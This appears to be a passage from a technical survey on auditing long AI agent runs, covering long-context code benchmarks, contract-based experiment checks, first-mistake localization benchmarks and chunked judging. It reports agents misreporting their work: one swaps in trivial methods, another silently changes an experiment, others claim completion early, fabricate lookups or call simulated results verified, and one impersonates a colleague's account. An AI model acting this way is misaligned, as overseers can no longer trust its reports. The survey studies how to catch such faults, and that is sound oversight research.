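An audit of a full run would still be harder. Baumgärtner and Gurevych left out most data files and stripped the outputs from notebooks, so the models had few results or logs to connect. They also didn't count a wrong default setting as a mismatch if a configuration could correct it. Each planted error changed 1.08 files on average, so the code evidence for it was usually in one file.

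### Questions and bugs that span many files

The software benchmark *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) uses longer inputs, giving models up to a million tokens of real code and two kinds of task. In one, the model answers a four-option question about how the code works. In the other, it must fix a reported bug, and the fix counts only if it passes all the tests for that bug. The bug-fixing prompt includes the files that need changing, plus random files from the same project to reach the target length.

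| Model and task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 256,000 | 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | 65.5% | 71.7% | 66.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs | 29% | 15% | 3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs | 23% | 22% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1, bugs | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

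The newest models tested date from spring 2025, and current ones are far better at fixing bugs, but the contrast between the tasks may still be informative. As inputs grew longer, accuracy on questions mostly held up, while repair success collapsed at some point for the models that could repair bugs at all. A multiple-choice question may need only one passage, and a guess is right a quarter of the time, whereas a repair fails if any part of it is wrong.

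However, the scores don't isolate the effect of length. Each length uses different bugs from different projects, and the bugs at a million tokens may be harder. GPT-4.1's scores can't be due to length either, since it failed almost everywhere.

Rando and colleagues also compared prompts with long files to prompts with short ones, within groups of similar total length. Gemini 2 Flash answered more questions correctly with the longer files in five of six groups, by nearly 40 points in one. For a given total length, longer files mean fewer files, so the model may have had fewer links between files to follow. The groups were small and the projects differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that dividing evidence among more files lowers accuracy.

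*LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work, with 8,000 scenarios built from 1,000 artificial software projects. The tasks include tracing bugs, restructuring code across files and continuing work from earlier sessions. One of its 17 metrics measures how accurately a model follows dependencies between files. But its harder scenarios are also longer by design. The "easy" ones have 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and the "expert" ones 500,000 to a million, so lower scores on the expert scenarios could come from either the added length or the added difficulty.

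### Separating length from difficulty

An auditor can fix most failures by reading less at a time if length causes them, but shorter inputs will help less if the links between code, configurations and logs are themselves hard to follow. Changing only the length while keeping the task the same is the cleanest way to tell which is the cause.

Du and colleagues did this with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between the problem and the instruction to solve it, GPT-4o's score fell 3.1 points from 68.3%, and Gemini 2.0's fell 1.8 points from 86.0%. Length alone therefore lowered these models' scores only slightly when everything they needed was in one place, although blank space is easier to ignore than a project's other files.

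*Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) moves a piece of code to different positions in a long input. The strongest models could repeat the code almost perfectly at any position, but how well they predicted its output depended on where it was. Their scores had median drops of 53% on one test and up to 93% on a more demanding one, relative to each model's best score at the same length.

The opposite approach is to test whether models still fail when the input is short. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 10,000 tokens containing only the files that a software test uses, and asked for the value the test should produce. In one example, the answer is the shape of a temperature grid, (90, 180, 1). The 90 and 180 appear in the test, but the 1 comes from definitions in other files.

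The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 69.1% right. When a keyword search chose the files instead, it scored 58.5% with 10,000 tokens and 58.3% with 30,000. The extra text made almost no difference overall, but it may have helped by including more of the right files and hurt by including more of the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also asked models to list the files that a test runs through. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, at 55.8%, even with no irrelevant files in the input. Of the files DeepSeek-R1 listed, 95.2% were correct, but it found only 35.7% of the files the test runs through. The models tended to name files that the test imports directly and miss those further along the chain. Some of the files they missed may not have been in the input, which the paper describes in one place as containing the whole chain and in another as a subset. The models date from 2025, and a current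 one should do better on both tasks.

More recently, *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that require several repairs that depend on one another. The models succeeded less often as the number of dependent repairs grew, even among runs with prompts of similar length. Among runs of the same task, those with longer prompts did slightly better, if anything. The decline with more repairs is roughly what the p^k formula predicts, since each extra repair is another chance to fail.

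*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of 100 bugs when it worked as an agent in short steps, but none when it received 64,000 tokens, including every file it needed, and had to write the fix in one go. The two setups differ in more than length. An agent can run its code and try again, while many of the one-shot fixes failed because they had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. Without a one-shot test on short inputs, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to length.

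Both causes are probably real. Length causes the most trouble when a model has to work out what something means, and a chain of dependencies is hard to follow even in a few pages. Cutting a record into short pieces would reduce the first problem, but the auditor would still have to connect the pieces.

### Constraints set in one place and broken in another

Sometimes every file looks fine by itself, and the fault is that the code breaks a rule written elsewhere. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, call these faults "methodological hallucinations". They define them as silent violations of constraints on an experiment, in code that still runs and gives plausible results. They had agents reproduce published machine-learning research and found five types:

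- The agent replaces the method with something trivial. In one run, a text generator failed to compile, so the agent substituted a lookup of exact matches, which met the target scores without any training.
- It changes the experiment without saying so, for example by training a model from scratch after failing to download the pretrained one.
- It runs the experiment at too small a scale, where the method's advantage disappears, and draws the wrong conclusion.
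- It reports correct numbers under the wrong names, so that automatic checks reject them.
- It stops early and claims to have finished. One agent tested one of three required configurations.

The ABE-Ralph framework begins by writing the constraints into a contract, a structured text file that programs can read. The contract lists the components the code must contain, the data and training the experiment must use, and the measures that decide the outcome. It also limits how the agent may respond to a failure. For instance, if the computer runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels.

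After the run, the framework compares the results with the contract in three ways:

1. A numerical check asks whether the method beats or trails its baseline as it did in the original paper, and whether its score m is close enough to the paper's score m*. The condition is |m − m*| / |m*| ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance set in advance.
2. A semantic check compares the contract with the logs and results, looking for shortcuts such as hard-coded answers.
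3. A structural check parses the code and compares the pattern of function calls with that of the original method. It fails if a required component is missing or is only an empty stand-in.

A run passes only if it passes all three checks. The contract specifies what to look for in each check, so the auditor doesn't have to remember a limit from one file while reading another.

In 30 reproduction runs, the framework achieved what Yu and colleagues call a robust execution rate of 93%, but only 13 runs (43%) were free of the five faults. An auditor who checked only that the code ran would have missed most of the problems. Of the 17 flawed runs, 16 were incomplete, six silently changed the experiment, and five replaced the method. Incompleteness is easier to spot than a subtle change to the method.

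The framework scored 58.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of reliability, rigor and completeness, compared with 51.0 for Claude Code, a general coding agent. Claude Code often skipped parts of a network or lowered the image resolution, even though its prompt contained the same constraints. When the team switched off one check at a time, the average score fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural one and 5.5 without the semantic one. The semantic check was therefore the most useful, but it also relies most on interpretation, where a model is most likely to miss something.

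These experiments measure how good the finished work was. They don't show what share of known violations the checks catch, or how many of their alarms are false. The method also works best with a published paper to compare against, and original research has no reference score or code.

A contract could still help with the invented run if it required that no row appear in both the training and test data. A short program could then compare the two files before training began and find the leak without reading the trajectory. But somebody would have to think of that rule in advance. A contract that only set a minimum size for the training data would not catch the leak, because the leaked test rows make the file larger.

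## Tracing a failure back to its first mistake

To find a fault that no contract anticipated, an auditor usually starts from a doubtful result and works backward to the step that caused it. That step can be hard to find because an agent usually builds on its mistakes.

### How a false belief spreads

At each step, the model's input includes the record of its earlier steps, or a summary of them, with nothing to mark which statements the agent has checked. A false statement made at step 20 therefore stays in the input at every later step until the agent corrects or drops it. Meanwhile, the agent bases plans on it, writes it into files and passes it to other agents. Compaction can make this worse, because a summary may keep the false statement and omit the evidence against it.

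*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning case in which an agent, at step 73, recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for a two-night stay. Later steps carried the wrong price into the plan, and repeated checks did not catch it. The agents fixed an arithmetic error in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. An auditor who read only the end of that run would see an agent that waits too long, and might recommend a time limit, which would only make the run fail sooner.

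Models that audit trajectories also tend to mistake the symptom of a failure for its cause. In an example from *AgentTrace* (2026), a coding agent types "=" instead of "==" at step 3, a reviewing agent approves the code at step 4, and the program crashes at step 5. When asked for the root cause, a language model chose step 5. In an example from *AgenTracer* (2025), an agent had to find the region with the highest sales, but it fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2. The small model Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 indicated that the error at step 6 might have a deeper cause, but only a model trained for the task identified step 2. Both papers use these examples to demonstrate their own tools, so the examples don't show how common the mistake is.

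*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) starts at the step where an error surfaces and follows dependencies backward to the step that contains the defect. It considers only steps that directly or indirectly influenced the failure. In the invented run, this would keep the three steps that matter and remove most of the other 1,197, if the record shows which steps read and wrote each file.

### First mistake and critical error

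"The step that caused the failure" can mean either the first mistake, which is the earliest incorrect step in a run, or the critical error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The two differ whenever an agent repairs its first mistake and later makes another that it doesn't repair.

Suppose the invented run had one more problem near the start:

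- At step 12 the agent reads the labels from the wrong column.
- At step 15 a check fails, and the agent switches to the right column.
- At step 40 it saves the file that contains test rows, and the run continues as before.

The first mistake is now step 12. Correcting it would save three steps, but the 91% score would still be useless. The critical error is step 40, because if the agent had left the test rows out of that file, the rest of the run would have produced a valid score. Correcting step 310 would also have worked, but step 40 comes earlier. An auditor who stops at the first incorrect step will report step 12 and miss the leak. This is a realistic danger because, according to the TrajDebug project, agents later repair most of their local errors.

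Step 40 may not even be a mistake, because the agent could have had a good reason to save a mixed file. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tell their judges to assess each step only on the information available at that point. By that rule, step 40 is fine and the agent went wrong at step 310. The definition of a critical error, however, depends on hindsight. Three careful auditors could therefore each name a different step (12, 40 or 310), and each would be right by some definition.

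Benchmarks differ on this too. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired at the end, which rules out step 12. *AgentRx*, by Barke, Goyal and colleagues, marks one critical failure step in each of 115 failed runs, while *TRAIL* provides 148 traces annotated by type of error. Scores on these benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

The most direct way to confirm a critical error is to fix the step and rerun the rest. *REFLECT* proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a patch for it, and uses any change in the outcome to refine the diagnosis. For the invented run, a replay from step 40 could mean repeating 1,160 steps. Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so a replay might succeed for reasons unrelated to the patch, and the auditor would need some unpatched replays for comparison. Replaying also requires a reliable way to recognize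 success. The repaired run would probably report less than 91%, so a program that judged runs by their accuracy would rate it worse than the original.

### Where errors enter and when they show

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents working in a terminal, with seven models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on track at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16, so a run is often already lost by the time anything looks wrong.

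Two people reviewed each run and agreed closely, but both worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more alike.

Wang and colleagues looked at 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. All but seven came from Who&When, a public collection whose human annotators had already marked a decisive step in each run. Wang and colleagues had a separate instance of Claude read each trajectory in full and record where the error began, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

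The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the final symptom was 67% of the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the errors, and fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never happened, accounted for 26%. Another 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. These took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for fabrications.

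In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent told to verify some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it. None of the responses fully removed the error.

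Evidence that an agent failed to use is often still available to an auditor. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have noticed 74% of the failures. They didn't rerun any agents with such a judge, so the estimate doesn't show how many runs it would have saved.

In the 88 runs from Who&When, which already had human labels, Claude's starting point matched the human-marked step in 40, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan, and the human-marked step acted on it. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 later cases by hand. In most of them, the human-marked step was a real error that the agents went on to repair, and a different error caused the failure, so human annotators can evidently mistake a repaired error for the cause too.

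The study has no human check of Claude's labels beyond these comparisons. It also excluded seven trajectories longer than 200,000 characters (about 50,000 tokens) on the grounds that nobody can read them in one pass. The invented run is 12 times as long as that cutoff.

### Traverse

Traverse, a benchmark released in September 2026, tests whether models can find the first mistake in a run. It began with 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and language models classified 6,967 mistakes from the first two domains.

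The team's step labels show that mistakes cluster. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Mistakes would cluster if some runs were much harder than others, so clustering alone doesn't show that one mistake causes the next. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that steps go wrong independently of one another, with a 1% chance per step in nine runs out of ten and a 50% chance in the tenth. If the runs are equally long, a step will be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one. Those rates are close to the ones for software engineering.

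The content of the mistakes is better evidence of causation. Model judges sorted them into new faults and consequences of earlier ones, and the share of new faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Bad actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. An auditor who searches the log for failed commands will therefore mostly find consequences of earlier mistakes.

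Checking the end of the run works no better, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use.

Agents rarely notice their first mistake unless the computer returns an error message; without one, they notice it in about one run in seven. Noticing also seems to help them recover less than one would expect. In software engineering, agents recovered from 76% of first mistakes whether or not they noticed them, apparently because failing tests forced a fix. In computer use, they recovered from 18% of the mistakes they noticed and 16% of those they didn't. The team considers these recovery results tentative. A data leak like the one in the invented run produces no error message and fails no test, so an agent would probably miss it.

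### How well models find the first mistake

The benchmark has 1,423 runs with human labels, of which 885 contain a mistake. The runs come from SWE-bench (fixing reported bugs in real software), TerminalBench (tasks in a Linux terminal) and BixBench (data analysis in biology). Six models read each run in a single prompt and gave the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if they found none. The table shows how often the models named the exact step in runs with a mistake, followed by how often they came within three steps of it.

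| Model | SWE-bench | TerminalBench | BixBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% / 45.8% | 29.9% / 53.2% | 57.9% / 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% / 48.7% | 32.3% / 53.5% | 63.2% / 78.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% / 32.4% | 22.7% / 39.9% | 52.6% / 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% / 31.5% | 27.7% / 46.8% | 36.8% / 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% / 30.7% | 32.2% / 54.2% | 50.0% / 81.6% |
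| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% / 17.3% | 24.6% / 41.9% | 39.5% / 76.3% |

On the two longer sets, no model identified the exact step of the first mistake in more than a third of runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raises the best scores to about half. This is useful because a person could check seven steps instead of the whole run, but those steps would miss the first mistake about half the time. The tolerance means little for the science runs, which are short. Half of their first mistakes fall in the first three steps, so always guessing the fourth step would come within three steps at least half the time.

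The models also had to decide whether a run contained any mistake, and they were biased in different directions. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but its precision of 61% implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the faulty runs and about 17% of the correct ones.

This explains much of Opus 4.6's poor results in the table, since a model that labels a faulty run clean can't get credit for naming the step. Among the faulty SWE-bench runs that each model flagged, Opus 4.6 named the exact step in 23%, GPT-5.5 in 27%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%.

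Traverse concludes from its F1 scores on SWE-bench and TerminalBench that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, but the best of those scores are only slightly higher than an auditor would get by flagging every run without reading any. On SWE-bench, where 51% of runs are faulty, flagging every run gives an F1 of 67.5%. The best model scored 69.9%, and five of the six models scored below 67.5%. On TerminalBench, where 75% of runs are faulty, flagging every run gives 85.7%, and the best model scored 88.2%. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the faulty runs there but also flagged about 80% of the correct ones. The best model clearly beat flagging every run only on the science runs, with an F1 of 80.0% compared with 54.3%.

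Newer models should do better than these six. GPT-5.6 Sol, released after all of them, named the exact step in 17.0% of 200 runs from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark when it read the whole record. But those runs are several times longer, and the benchmark defines the target step differently.

### A small model trained for the task

The Traverse team also trained its own judge, Scout, from a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters. The team first gave Gemini 3 Flash runs with the correct label for every step, had it write out the reasoning behind the labels, and trained Scout to imitate that reasoning. It then trained Scout further on the same runs, rewarding it for agreeing with the human labels.

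The reward needed some care because most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the reward were the average of the two, a model could get 0.5 by calling every step correct. The team used the product instead, which is zero for that strategy. For a faulty run, the full reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

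where V is 1 if the overall verdict on the run is right and 0 otherwise. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any individual mistake. For a run with no mistakes, the product gives way to a score of 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

According to the team, Scout locates failures far better than the much larger general models, including in science runs, which it was not trained on. The team also used Scout to choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout scored 78.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.8% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 77.4%, so Scout led Gemini 3.0 Flash by three tasks in 500. Choosing among attempts mostly tests whether a judge can tell good runs from bad ones, which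 it could do well without knowing where the bad ones went wrong.

Scout shows that training helps, but in its current form it couldn't audit the invented run. The first stage of its training used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about a fifth of that run's length. The second stage limited its answers to about 8,000 tokens, which is fewer than seven for each of 1,200 steps.

*Error Trace Regression* compares each step with steps from healthy runs to get an anomaly score, then uses the score and the step's position to estimate the probability that the run will fail. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the method had a sensitivity of 0.81 for the root-cause step, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that uses the probabilities a model assigns to each step. Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so the 0.81 isn't comparable with the exact-match scores above. The method may have trouble detecting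 faults like the leak, because saving a mixed data file is normal.

### Is length the cause?

The Traverse team argues that length itself makes runs harder to diagnose. The best exact score is 63.2% on the science runs, where the median faulty run has 9.5 steps, and 26.8% and 32.3% on the other two sets, where the medians are 23 and 24 steps. But the sets also differ in subject and in the agents that produced the runs. The 63.2% is also uncertain, with a range of about 47% to 77%, because there are only 38 faulty science runs. The team says the effect also holds within each domain, but the September text cites an unfinished "Extended Data Fig. X" for this and gives no numbers.

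Exact match is also harder on longer runs because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right about 10.5% of the time in a run of 9.5 steps and 4.3% in a run of 23. The best models scored about six times the chance rate on both the science runs and SWE-bench, and nearly eight times on TerminalBench, so relative to chance they did no worse on longer runs. But GPT-5.5's average error was larger on the longer SWE-bench runs, even as a share of run length. It was 1.5 steps on the science runs, or 13% of their average length, and 6.9 steps on SWE-bench, or 25%.

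Domain also matters. Faulty runs in SWE-bench and TerminalBench have nearly the same median length, but Opus 4.6 identified the exact step more than three times as often on TerminalBench.

Fan and colleagues offer a better comparison because they look at length within each dataset. For their benchmark, people labeled every step in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. If a step is incorrect, later steps that depend on it also count as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error in 65.8% of runs.

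On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, accuracy at judging individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the model. Accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points, so length seems to affect this task more.

Part of this drop may come from the mix of runs, though. A model gets credit on a run without errors by flagging nothing, which is easier than naming a step. In three of the four datasets, unsuccessful runs are longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contains more runs where the model has to name a step. The runs are also short by the standards of an audit, since unsuccessful runs average under 16 agent steps even in the dataset where they are longest.

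Zhang and colleagues' 1,140 failed runs are much longer, with a median of 145 steps, and in the median run 48 steps follow the root cause. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the whole record, identified the exact root-cause step in 21.4% of runs with 10 to 63 steps and in 1.9% of those with 221 or more. Zhang and colleagues caution that the drop isn't purely an effect of length, because the short and long groups contain different kinds of task. Software repair runs average 287 steps, while web browsing runs average 59. Within single kinds of task, in two of the five sources, all six methods they tested did worse on the runs with the most text, but the pattern varied in the other three. Accuracy also didn't fall consistently as the distance from the root cause to the end of the run grew.

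A clean test of length would add harmless steps to a faulty run and ask the model to find the same mistake again. Martin and Roger came close when they hid dangerous actions behind 800,000 tokens of benign activity, and they found a large effect. But they tested whether models noticed the actions, not whether models could trace a failure to its source. Length probably makes tracing harder, but these studies don't show by how much.

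The scores are also limited because people don't always agree on where a run went wrong. The Traverse annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Assuming chance agreement of 5% to 30%, they gave the same answer in roughly 74% to 81% of cases. On Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a model that misses the official step in such a run may have picked one that a careful person would also pick.

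In the full Traverse collection, about 43% of failed runs had no identifiable turning point and went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions. The localization scores exclude these runs because they have no single correct step to name. Auditors will still encounter such runs, and asking for one step number encourages a made-up answer.

Asking for the chain of steps that led to the failure may be better. For the invented run, "step 40 put test rows in the file and step 310 trained on it" is more useful than either step number alone. It is also easier to check, because a person can open both steps and see whether the file names match.

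## Judging the record in chunks

Most models in those studies read each run in a single prompt. An auditor can instead cut the record into contiguous chunks and have a model judge each one in its own prompt. Every prompt is then short, so the model is less likely to overlook a detail, and the auditor can handle a record of any length. But no single judgment draws on the whole run.

### The procedure

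Chunked judging works as follows:

1. Choose boundaries that divide the record into chunks.
2. For each chunk, give a model the task statement, the chunk and perhaps some neighboring text, and ask whether the chunk contains an error.
3. Combine the verdicts. Under the simplest rule, a run fails if any of its chunks fails, and the earliest flagged chunk gives the location of the error.

Whether an action is wrong depends on the agent's goal, so the model needs the task statement. Neighboring text helps it interpret lines such as "use the same settings as before".

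Fixed token windows are the easiest way to split a record, but they ignore content and can cut a step in two. With chunks of 20,000 tokens, the first boundary in the invented run falls at the end of step 40. If each step before it were slightly longer than 500 tokens, the command that saves the data file could end up in chunk 1 and the row count in chunk 2. Overlapping windows repeat the end of each chunk at the start of the next, so any passage shorter than the overlap appears whole in at least one chunk, though two judges may flag the same error.

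An auditor can also judge one step at a time. This shows exactly where a problem is, but a step often makes no sense without the ones before it, so the auditor has to decide how many earlier steps to include.

Logging software for agents often stores a run as a tree of spans. Each span is one logged unit of activity, such as a model call or a tool call, under the agent or subtask that started it. Splitting the log between spans keeps each action whole, and the tree shows which neighboring spans are relevant. *TELBench*, the test set in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), instead groups steps into spans by meaning, with about 12 spans per trajectory. It includes only runs that could be divided consistently, so some real logs probably don't divide cleanly.

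In binary search, the model reads the whole log and predicts which half contains the error. It then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

The table shows what each method would involve for the invented run. The token counts leave out the task statement, which each judgment repeats.

| Method | Judgments | Tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole record | 1 | 0.6 million |
| Windows of 20,000 tokens | 30 | 0.6 million |
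| The same windows with 20% overlap | 38 | 0.75 million |
| One step, alone | 1,200 | 0.6 million |
| One step, with the ten before it | 1,200 | 6.6 million |
| One step, with all the steps before it | 1,200 | 360 million |
| Repeated halving | up to 11 | 1.2 million |

Most of these methods are affordable. The exception is judging each step with its full history, which would cost about $2,900 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, compared with $4.80 for a single reading.

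### The invented run in 30 chunks

At 20,000 tokens per chunk, each chunk of the invented run holds 40 steps. Step 40, which saves the file with test rows, is in chunk 1. Step 310, which trains on that file, is in chunk 8, and step 1,150, which reports 91% accuracy, is in chunk 29.

None of these steps looks wrong by itself, so even if 30 judges each read their own chunk perfectly, none would report an error.

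Overlapping the chunks doesn't help, because the three steps are too far apart. A chunk would need at least 271 steps, or about 136,000 tokens, to include both step 40 and step 310. It would need 1,111 steps, or 93% of the record, to include all three. The judges could report facts such as "this file contains test rows" instead of verdicts, but somebody would then have to merge their notes, which amounts to summarizing the record.

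Chunked judging works best for errors that are visible in one place, such as a failed command that the agent ignores or a claim that contradicts the output just above it.

### How verdicts add up

If a judge wrongly flags a clean chunk with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n clean chunks is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

A judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks (f = 2%) would fail 45% of clean runs split into 30 chunks (n = 30). At the same error rate, judging 1,200 steps one at a time would produce an average of 24 false flags per run. To wrongly fail only 5% of clean runs, the judge of 30 chunks would need a false-flag rate of 0.17%.

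False flags probably aren't independent, since an odd file name or an unusual but valid method may recur throughout a run and trigger the judge each time. The false flags would then be concentrated in fewer runs, so fewer than 45% of clean runs would have at least one. The average would still be 0.6 false flags per clean run.

Requiring two flagged chunks before a run fails would lower the share of clean runs that fail from 45% to 12%, but it would also pass any run whose only error shows in one chunk. Checking each flagged chunk a second time seems better. A hundred clean runs would produce about 60 flagged chunks, containing 1.2 million of the original 60 million tokens, so a stronger model or a person could check them all. The second check can't recover errors that the first one missed.

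False flags do more harm if the judge reads in order and stops at the first step it considers wrong. With a 2% false-flag rate, it has a 45% chance of reaching step 40 and a 0.2% chance of reaching step 310.

Halving compounds errors too. A model that picks the correct half 90% of the time has a 31% chance of making 11 correct choices in a row. The first choice matters most, but the model still has to read the entire record to make it.

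In the invented run, if the 91% score looks suspicious, the model may select steps 601 to 1,200 and never return to the leak. If it selects the first half instead, it leaves out the claim of held-out accuracy, and the next cut, at step 300, separates the other two relevant steps.

### Three ways to read a failed log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares reading the whole record, reading it step by step and halving it, using logs of real failures. The dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed logs from teams of agents answering questions that require research. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and have 5 to 130 steps each.

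Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the logs, identifying the responsible agent and the critical error in each. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The judge, GPT-4o, stopped at the first step it considered wrong when reading step by step. It had the correct answer to the agents' question in one setting but not in the other, and the accuracies below are averages of the two. The last column gives the average number of tokens per log for the hand-designed team.

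| Method | Right agent, algorithm-made teams | Right agent, hand-designed team | Right step, algorithm-made teams | Right step, hand-designed team | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |
| Whole record | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

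Reading the whole record was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent. This makes sense because the judge has to compare several agents' actions, and a judge that stops early hasn't read the later ones.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues conclude that reading in pieces is better for finding the step, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the hand-designed team's logs, the gap between 4.4% and 7.9% is about two logs out of 58. The gap is larger on the short logs, but the two methods that read in pieces only raised GPT-4o from below chance to slightly above it.

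Whole-record reading also landed within five steps of the right one more often, in 43.1% of the hand-designed team's logs, compared with 33.6% for step-by-step reading and 36.2% for halving. A person who plans to check the surrounding steps anyway would do better with the whole-record answer. Halving cost twice as much as whole-record reading, as expected from the arithmetic, and step-by-step reading cost five times as much.

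A hybrid method read the whole record to pick the agent, then checked only that agent's steps one by one. It named the right step in 12.3% of the hand-designed team's logs and cost almost nine times as much as whole-record reading alone.

All three basic methods scored close to 0% on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Step-by-step reading declined most sharply, as one would expect if the judge often stops too soon.

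### Later results on Who&When

Newer models do much better on the same logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, who built the *LongRCA Bench* collection of long failed runs, also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 184 Who&When logs. The three basic methods and two more elaborate ones named the right step in 30.4% to 36.4% of logs. GPT-4o's results for the basic methods work out to about 10% to 16% over the same logs, so changing the model made more difference than changing the reading method.

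*FALAT* (2026) describes a system that searches the log by following dependencies between steps. It scored 46.0% on the logs from algorithm-made teams and 29.1% on the others, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 without it. Its advantage may depend on the model or the setup, because it was also one of the two elaborate methods in the DeepSeek test, where it scored in the same range as the basic ones.

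*StepFinder* (2026) replaces the language-model judge with a smaller model trained to rank steps by how likely each is to be the cause. On the hand-designed team's logs, it was more than three times as accurate as step-by-step judging. It can also give a person a short list of steps to check, which is more useful than a single guess that is usually wrong.

*Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Pachedzhiev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests chunking more directly. In it, GPT-4.1 mini judged the 58 logs from the hand-designed team. In the chunked version, the model first listed the task's requirements and the visible symptoms of failure. It then read overlapping chunks of 25 steps, with 5 steps shared between neighbors, and nominated steps that might have caused the symptoms. Another prompt narrowed the nominations to five or fewer. The final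 judge got the full log with these steps marked and could still choose any step.

The chunked version found the right step in 17 logs, direct reading found it in 14, and marking five random steps gave 13. The chunked version used 75,323 tokens per log, and direct reading used 17,837. The chunk stage was the weak point, since it failed to nominate the right step in 26 of the 58 logs. The narrowing stage kept the right step in 26 of the other 32 logs.

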